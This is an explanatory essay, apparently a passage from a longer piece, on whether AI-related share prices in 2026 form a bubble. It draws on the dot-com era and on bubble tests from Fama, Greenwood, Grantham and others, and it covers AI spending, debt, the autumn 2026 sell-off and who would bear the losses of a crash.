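### The case that the prices were reasonable

A price can be reasonable when investors pay it and still lead to poor returns. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), Pástor and Veronesi argue that critics mistakenly treated the growth rate as known. If growth is uncertain, a lower average growth forecast is enough to justify the same price.

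Suppose investors require a return of 20% a year and a company will pay a dividend of $1 next year. If everyone knows that the dividend will grow by 18% a year forever, the share is worth 1 ÷ (0.20 − 0.18), or $50. Now suppose growth will be either 18.9% or 9%, with equal chances. The share is worth $91 in the first case and $9 in the second, so the average is again $50, but the average growth rate is only 14%. If news then shows that growth will be 9%, the price falls by 82%, even though investors were not mistaken to pay $50 before the news.

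No company can grow by 18.9% a year forever, so in Pástor and Veronesi's full model, competition eventually ends the unusual profits. They found that the uncertainty needed to justify the Nasdaq's peak was high but plausible. That uncertainty would also help explain why internet shares moved by 7.4% on a typical day, compared with 3.5% for other companies. Ofek and Richardson saw the same swings as a sign of people trading on noise.

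Schwartz and Moon's valuation of Amazon is evidence against Pástor and Veronesi, since it allowed for uncertain growth and still came to a sixth of the market price. But Schwartz and Moon fixed the profit margin in advance, and uncertainty about margins would have raised their estimate. Uncertainty may well account for a good part of the high prices of large, profitable companies such as Microsoft, but it can't explain why investors sometimes paid two different prices for the same thing.

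On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold 6% of Palm, its handheld computer business, to the public. It planned to give the other 94% to its own shareholders within six months. At the end of that day, investors valued Palm at $53.4 billion and 3Com at $28.5 billion. 3Com's stake in Palm was worth about $50 billion, so the prices implied that the rest of 3Com, which had cash and a working business, was worth about minus $22 billion. Anyone who wanted Palm shares could have got them more cheaply by buying 3Com. The gap lasted more than two months, and uncertainty about Palm's growth doesn't explain it, because the same uncertainty affected both companies.

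### Why doubters had so little influence

An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Ofek and Richardson found that shorting internet shares was difficult and dangerous. Few owners would lend them, and borrowing Palm shares could cost 30% a year. A portfolio spread equally across internet companies rose by 64% in its best month. An investor who sold $100 of it short at the start of that month lost $64, and might have had to give up long before the crash.

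Many insiders could not sell either. An internet company typically sold 15–20% of its shares when it listed, and lock-ups barred the sale of the rest for some months. The public price therefore depended on the most enthusiastic buyers, who held the minority of shares that could trade. In the spring of 2000, lock-ups expired on about $250 billion of shares in a sector worth some $900 billion. *DotCom Mania* (Ofek and Richardson, 2003) links the fall in prices to the many new sellers. The timing fits, but other events may have contributed. Kiplinger attributes the turn to AOL's $182 billion purchase of the media company Time Warner, which it thinks made investors more realistic.

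There is little evidence that insiders knew their shares were overpriced. Ofek and Richardson cite two studies from 2000, which found that insider sales at internet companies were not followed by the usual poor returns. Those studies came too early to cover most of the crash. But in a Duke University survey of finance chiefs in March 2000, 82% thought their own company's shares were too cheap and only 3% thought they were too expensive. Managers were as optimistic as outside investors, so their confidence was not good evidence that shares were reasonably priced.

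### What the surplus network was worth to others

Customers and later companies got much of the benefit that the builders had paid for. Between 2000 and 2004, American companies sold more than $30 billion of telecoms networks abroad for about $4 billion, according to an OECD estimate cited by Caslon Analytics. To earn 10% a year, an owner who paid $30 billion needs an annual profit of $3 billion, while one who paid $4 billion needs only $400 million. The new owners could therefore charge prices that would have ruined the old ones.

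Carriers probably never used much of the fibre, because better fibre soon came on the market. But they had commonly laid four pipes and put fibre in only one, and some later pulled the better fibre through the empty pipes without digging again.

Companies that used the internet generally earned higher returns for their shareholders than companies that supplied it. Zweig asked a fund manager for the 100 best-performing shares of the decade after the peak, and only eight were technology companies. Energy, healthcare and industrial companies dominated the list, although their lower starting prices helped as much as their use of the internet.

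Most of the largest internet companies also came later. Of the ten biggest in the Dow Jones Internet Index in 2024, only two had been publicly traded 25 years earlier. An investor who bought internet shares at the peak in March 2000 couldn't have bought Google, which was still private, or Facebook, which didn't exist yet.

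## Judging whether AI prices are a bubble

Most people who bought railway shares in 1845 or internet shares in 2000 learned years later that they had paid too much. Economists have looked for ways to tell sooner whether prices are too high, and some have applied their tests to AI shares.

A bubble usually means a price that no reasonable estimate of future profits could justify. Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics who doubts that bubbles exist, uses a stricter definition: an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By his definition, a price rise that ends in a crash was a bubble only if somebody could have predicted the crash.

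### After an industry doubles

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, used American share prices from 1926 to 2014 to test Fama's view. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the industry's shares crashed, falling by 40% or more within the next two years.

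| Rise over two years, in total and beyond the market's | Crashed, American industries | Crashed, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

A steep rise is therefore a warning of a crash, but a poor reason to sell. All 40 industries together returned about zero on average over the two years, the same as the whole market in those periods. The 21 that crashed lost 42% on average, and the other 19 gained 46%. Even the 21 rose another 30% on average before crashing. American health-care shares doubled between 1976 and 1978, then gained more than 65% a year for the next three years.

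Fama is therefore right about average returns after a doubling. After a rise of 150%, American industries trailed the market by about 10 percentage points over the next two years, but there were only 15 such cases. The 40 doublings also overlap, since four were parts of the internet boom.

Greenwood and colleagues found that crashes were more likely when the price rise had sped up, prices had become more volatile, companies had issued many new shares, and young companies' shares had risen more than those of old ones. At least two of these signs were present in 2026. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $195 billion at their listings, and the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, doubled in under six months.

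That index rose from 7,083 at the end of 2025 to a record 14,635 on 22 June 2026. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by the end of November it was 35.5% below the record, a few points short of a crash by the 40% standard. But the index was still 33% above its level at the end of 2025, so a sceptic who sold chip shares then had not yet gained by selling.

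### Prices far above their trend

Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, uses a simpler rule. In *Valuing AI* (2026), he defines a bubble as an inflation-adjusted price two standard deviations above its long-term trend. A standard deviation measures how far the price typically is from the trend. If it is 20%, a market whose trend value is 100 becomes a bubble at 140. If the deviations followed a bell curve, prices would be that high only about 2% of the time.

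GMO studied more than 300 such cases in shares, commodities and other assets. A few prices never came back down, including oil after 1970 and shares in India, because the trend had changed. But in large developed stock markets, every case before the present one, including those of 1929, 1972 and 2000, ended with the price falling back to its trend.

The exception so far is the American market since December 2021. It fell by 25% in 2022, as Grantham had expected, but prices rose sharply again after ChatGPT appeared. The S&P 500 was near 4,800 at the 2021 peak and 7,297 on 4 December 2026, so an investor who followed the rule in 2021 has missed a gain of about 50%. Grantham still expects a return to trend "sooner or later". He may be right, but he gives no deadline, so no result could prove him wrong.

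### Tests for explosive growth

A third kind of test looks at the shape of the price rise, on the theory that a bubble has to grow quickly to survive. Suppose a share costs $10 more than its profits justify, investors require a return of 10% a year, and each year there is a 20% chance that the extra $10 disappears. Investors will hold the share only if the extra grows by 37.5% in each year that it survives, since 0.8 × 1.375 is 1.10. If it survived for five years, the extra would be about $49.

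An ordinary share price behaves roughly like a random walk, in which tomorrow's price is today's plus an unpredictable change. In a period of explosive growth, the expected rise grows with the price. Statisticians estimate δ, the ratio of tomorrow's expected price to today's. If δ is 1, the price follows a random walk. If it is 1.01, a share at $100 will on average rise by $1 the next day, and a share at $200 by $2.

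Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, repeated this estimate day by day for 12 large technology companies and recorded when explosive growth began and ended. Their results, published in May, vary a lot from company to company:

| Company or index | Explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still going when the data ended |
| TSMC | From September 2025, still going |
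| Micron | From October 2025, still going |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Broadcom, Palantir, ASML, Meta | Short episodes only |
| Microsoft, Apple, Amazon | None |
| Nasdaq index | April 1995 to September 2000; none from 2020 to 2026 |

An older version of the test found explosive growth since 2022 in 11 of the 12 companies. It assumes that volatility is constant, so a rise in volatility can look like a bubble. Sarkar and Wells allow volatility to change, and found explosive growth in six companies: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. Their threshold would wrongly flag about one in ten shares without explosive growth, so one of the six could easily be a false alarm. Micron is the only company whose whole margin of error for δ lies above 1.

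The end of a supposed bubble can mean little for shareholders. Nvidia's shares reached $147 in November 2024, two months after its supposed bubble ended, and still cost about $153 after falling in November 2026. Elsewhere, the paper dates the episode from January to August 2024. The method can detect only one bubble per company, so it would have missed any second one at Nvidia.

### The fair value inside each test

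Suppose a company will earn and pay out $10 next year, and its profit will grow by 3% a year forever. If investors should require a return of 10% a year, the company is worth $143. If they should require 7%, it is worth $250. A market price of $200 would therefore be a bubble if the right rate is 10%, but a bargain if it is 7%. A test that assumes 10% may find a bubble only because that rate is too high.

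Fama calls this the joint-test problem. Wang and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that their approach has it too. Grantham's rule treats the long-term trend as fair value, which fails if companies have become permanently more profitable. The explosive-growth tests assume that growth in fair value doesn't speed up, but growth in expected profits at a company like Nvidia did. Greenwood and colleagues avoid estimating fair value by looking at what prices did afterwards, but they still need a normal return for comparison, and use the market's.

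Wang and Chen respond by using several methods and judging each part of the industry separately. In May 2026 they saw signs of a bubble among privately held model developers, AI applications with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They thought revenue better supported the prices of the largest chip and cloud companies. Sarkar and Wells, who published in the same month, disagree about where the bubble is, having found their clearest evidence among those large companies.

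### A boom and bust without a mistake

Pástor and Veronesi built the best-known model in which prices rise and crash although investors make no mistake. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, the steps are these:

1. A few small companies use a new technology, and nobody knows how productive it is. Investors can spread this risk by owning other shares, so they don't require a high return for it.
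2. The technology does better than expected. Forecasts of profit rise, and so do share prices.
3. The same good news makes it likelier that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Its risk would then affect every company, and investors could no longer avoid it by owning other shares. They require a higher return.
4. Late in the process, the higher required return outweighs the better profits, and prices fall.

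For example, a company that will pay out $10 next year, with payouts growing 5% a year, is worth $333 if investors require an 8% return. Good news that raises next year's payout to $12 would raise the company's value to $400. But if the required return also rises to 10%, its value falls to $240.

In hindsight, this rise and fall in prices looks like a bubble, but nobody could have predicted the fall. We see the pattern when we look back at technologies that succeeded, and investors at the time didn't know which ones would.

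*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) reruns the original computer code and shows that the model's prices crash only if the economy must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can determine whether the economy adopts the technology then or never, so the risk jumps. If the economy can adopt the technology whenever doing so is profitable, each piece of good news only brings adoption somewhat closer. The required return then rises gradually, the better profits outweigh the increase, and prices keep rising.

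Gutierrez and Ready also checked the model against the internet boom. If Pástor and Veronesi are right, internet companies' share prices should have fallen while their profits were still improving, but their profitability fell along with their shares. From late 2022 to the end of 2025, AI companies' share prices and profitability rose together. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that if AI shares crash, the spread of AI through the economy probably won't be the reason.

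The fall in autumn 2026 came after their study. Most of the worries investors reported then were about future sales and financing, which fits an ordinary loss of confidence in profits better than it fits Pástor and Veronesi's model.

### Overpricing that leaves something behind

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, asks whether prices that are too high could do lasting good. His model economy can settle in either of two states, one with little AI capital (such as data centres) and one with a lot, and investors price shares correctly in both.

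More AI capital gives the owners of capital a larger part of the economy's income. They save more as they get richer, and their savings pay for the larger stock of capital. An economy can therefore sustain a high level of AI capital once it has one, but correct share prices alone won't get it there. Excessive optimism can get it there by raising share prices, which makes it attractive to build more.

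The result depends on how long the optimism lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy has $100 of AI capital, that the high state becomes possible at $150, and that optimism adds $15 a year. If prices correct after three years, AI capital has reached $145 and shrinks back to $100. If they correct after four, it has reached $160 and keeps growing. People who bought shares near the top lose money in both cases, but in the second the economy keeps its capital and workers end up with higher wages.

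There are two difficulties in applying this argument to AI. Nobody knows where the threshold is. And AI chips, unlike railways, wear out in about four years, so the owners of $160 of chips would have to spend $40 a year to replace the ones that wear out, soon after losing a lot of money in the crash.

A bubble can also help society without any threshold. Suppose a data centre costs $100, and over its life earns its owners $60 and saves its users $70. Investors who knew this wouldn't build it. If they overestimate their profits and build it, they lose $40 and its users gain $70, so society is $30 better off. British railways in the nineteenth century and the fibre cables of the 1990s worked out roughly like this. But overoptimistic investors would also build the data centre if it saved its users only $30, and it would then waste $10 of labour, electricity and materials.

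### The value of AI shares against future profits

AI-related companies gained about $27 trillion in market value between November 2022 and July 2026, $8 trillion of it in the last seven months, according to Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026). The bank estimates that the extra profits AI could bring American companies have a present value of about $9 trillion.

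This gap is the best single argument that AI shares are too expensive, but it is less conclusive than it looks because companies such as Amazon and Microsoft would have gained some value without AI. If AI accounts for half of the $27 trillion, AI profits need to be only one and a half times the bank's estimate. Goldman Sachs thinks the gap can be closed, but only with increasingly optimistic assumptions, above all that AI companies will keep a larger share of the gains than companies normally do.

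The Center for Economic and Policy Research, an American think tank, doubts that AI share prices are justified. According to its *AI Bubble Monitor* (2026), buyers of AI shares are betting that output per hour of work will grow by 4–5% a year instead of 1.5–2%, that AI companies will keep much of the gain instead of losing it to competition, and that those companies will be American rather than Chinese. The economists it cites expect AI to add between 0.07 and 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The lowest estimate, by Daron Acemoglu, is probably too low because it dates from 2024, before companies used AI agents on a large scale. But even 0.6 points would leave growth well short of 4%.

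The stock market's price looks either normal or extreme relative to its profits, depending on which profits an analyst uses. Landoni and Wang's essay *AI Bubble* (2025, updated October 2026) gives two ratios for the S&P 500. The index traded at 19.0 times the profits that analysts expected for the next year, slightly below that ratio's average over the past ten years. It also traded at about 41 times its average inflation-adjusted profits over the past decade. This second ratio has averaged 17.6 since 1880 and has been higher only around its peak of 43.5 in early 2000.

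Both figures are correct, and together they imply that investors expect next year's profits to be more than twice the average of the past ten years. If profits reach that level and stay there, the market is not especially expensive. If they fell back to the ten-year average, today's buyers would have paid 41 times earnings.

The AI boom itself produces part of those profits. Suppose a cloud company buys a chip for $100, and the chipmaker makes $56 on it, which is Nvidia's margin. The chipmaker reports the $56 at once. The cloud company spreads the cost over four years, so it reports a $25 expense in the first year. Their combined profit rises by $31 that year, before any customer has paid to use the chip. In each of the next three years, the expense lowers their combined profit by $25, unless the cloud company's earnings from the chip or new orders from the boom offset it.

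Goldman Sachs worries less about a "valuation bubble" than about an "earnings bubble", in which prices are reasonable relative to profits but the profits are temporary. In October, for example, Nvidia traded at about 18 times its expected profit, a far lower multiple than the leading companies had in 2000. That is cheap only if its customers keep buying chips at this pace.

### Spending and borrowing

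Among those customers, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested about $411 billion in 2025 and planned $720–745 billion for 2026, according to Landoni and Wang. Meta's plan amounts to at least 65% of its 2025 revenue, and Microsoft's to 62%. The Next Web reported that, by Bloomberg's count, the four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

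How much revenue would pay for one year of this? The investor Harris Kupperman assumes that the equipment lasts ten years on average, that a quarter of revenue is left to cover wear and profit, and that investors want a 20% return. On those assumptions, the spending planned for 2026 needs $879 billion of revenue a year. Figures from the Boston Consulting Group, which assumes better margins and a lower return, bring this down to $261 billion. Customers now spend $200–250 billion a year on AI models and products, so even the lower figure means that their spending has to roughly double to pay for a single year's construction. (Some of the money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud services, so this overstates the problem somewhat.)

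Optimists reply that shortages of electricity, sites and equipment will stop companies from building too much, which could let the owners of existing data centres charge more. But investors didn't treat the prospect of delays as good news for those owners in November, when the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections made construction delays more likely. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that UBS analysts estimated delays could put about 30% of the new American data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, fell by 12% that day.

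At first the large companies paid for most of the spending out of their profits, but that is changing. The Next Web reported that Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow. AI-related corporate borrowing reached about $466 billion by October 2026, compared with $101 billion in all of 2025, according to Financial Times figures cited by Landoni and Wang. A broader Reuters count, cited in *Valuing AI*, rose from $166 billion in 2023 to $625 billion in 2025. The two counts evidently cover different kinds of debt, but both have grown several-fold.

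In July, Goldman Sachs said that very high investment was the only one of four warning signs from the late 1990s that was present. Profit margins had risen instead of falling, the American trade position was improving, and companies' finances were stable. Borrowing since then makes companies' finances less reassuring.

Some of the money also comes from suppliers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and, at Nvidia's margin, $5.6 billion of profit. If investors expect this every year and pay 25 times profit, they add $140 billion to its market value. But the chipmaker has exchanged chips that cost it $4.4 billion for a stake in a customer that may never make money. Wang and Chen count this circular financing among the industry's weaknesses. It is a reason to distrust some of the reported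 growth, but the sums, like those suppliers spent on shares in Anthropic's listing, are probably too small to explain the boom.

### The fall in autumn 2026

Many AI-related shares fell sharply in October and November. The chip index lost 15% and then 12%, a quarter of its value in total. The last time it fell by more than 10% two months in a row was in 2008.

The worst day was 5 November, when the chip index fell by 12.25%. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.52%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). Reuters attributed the fall to the election result and to doubts about financing and about the returns on AI spending. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record.

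Prices fell again on 4 December, when the chip index lost 6.4% and the Nasdaq lost 2.37% to close at 24,187. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, links the fall to the report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. But other bad news came out that day. According to 每日经济新闻, Nvidia confirmed that its quarterly accounts would be late because it had found serious weaknesses in its financial controls and senior managers had not reported relationships as company rules require. Official figures also showed that the United States had lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000.

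AI shares did not all fall together:

| Share or index | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip index | October and November | –25% |
| Marvell (networking chips) | November | –26% |
| Nvidia | November | –25% |
| Broadcom (chips) | November | –1% |
| Anthropic | 19 November to 3 December | +23% |

On 4 December, while Nvidia lost nearly 8%, Anthropic rose by more than 4% to another record, its seventh gain in a row.

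Investors have marked down the chipmakers, which Wang and Chen thought had better support from actual revenue, and marked up Anthropic, a model developer, from the group they thought was more exposed. There are three possible explanations, which may all be true. One is that cheaper chips and data centres would help Anthropic, which has to pay for them. Another is that OpenAI's weak sales are bad for its suppliers and good for Anthropic, its main rival. A third is that most of Anthropic's shareholders could not yet sell, so a fairly small number of enthusiastic buyers set the price.

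### What a fall proves

A 25% fall in a share price doesn't show that the earlier price was a bubble. Suppose a chipmaker's shares are worth $160 each if AI spending keeps growing for a decade, and $40 if it stops in 2028. If investors think the two are equally likely, they should pay $100. If bad news lowers the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 29%, they should pay about $75. Both prices are reasonable, given what investors knew at the time.

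The fall doesn't show that the danger is over either. The chip index is back near its level of April 2026, when it first passed 10,000 and few people thought it cheap. After March 2000, the Nasdaq took two and a half years to reach its lowest point, with several recoveries on the way. The fall does show that the price in June depended on beliefs that a few months of news could change. Whether those beliefs were reasonable depends mostly on the profits chip companies earn in the next few years.

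### Who would bear a larger fall

Shareholders would bear most of the losses if AI prices fell. At the beginning of 2026, American households held a larger part of their wealth in shares than ever before, according to *Valuing AI*. Anyone with an ordinary index fund has a good deal invested in AI companies. If half of the $27 trillion gain disappeared, shareholders would lose $13.5 trillion. Economists often assume that people cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. On that assumption, spending would fall by about $400 billion a year, equal to more than 1% of the American economy, although foreign shareholders would account for part of the cut.

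When a company borrows to invest, its lenders can lose money as well as its shareholders. If a company pays for a $100 data centre with its own money and the value falls by 30%, its shareholders lose $30. If it borrowed $80 of the $100 and then fails, the shareholders lose their $20 and the lenders lose $10. Lenders can be hard to identify, because companies often borrow through separate legal entities. Meta's $30 billion data centre Hyperion, for instance, belongs to a separate entity managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, and that entity's debt doesn't appear in Meta's accounts. The credit-rating agency S&P Global warned in October that some technology companies may be more exposed to AI debt than is clear from their published figures. Landoni and Wang don't think this threatens the financial system so far, but they no longer consider the boom's reliance on shareholders' money a sufficient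 safeguard.

Workers would lose too if companies stopped building data centres. Goldman Sachs points out that the American economy outside AI is considerably weaker than it was in the late 1990s, and that AI investment may be hiding this. Builders and equipment makers would therefore lose work at a time when other employers were not hiring much.

Damodaran expects an AI crash to do more harm than the one in 2000 because the industry has spent so much borrowed money on physical equipment, according to The Decoder's *NYU finance professor Damodaran warns an AI crash could hit harder*. He also worries about what happens if the optimists are right. He thinks the profits that would justify today's prices can come only from replacing whole jobs, and that half of white-collar workers could lose theirs.
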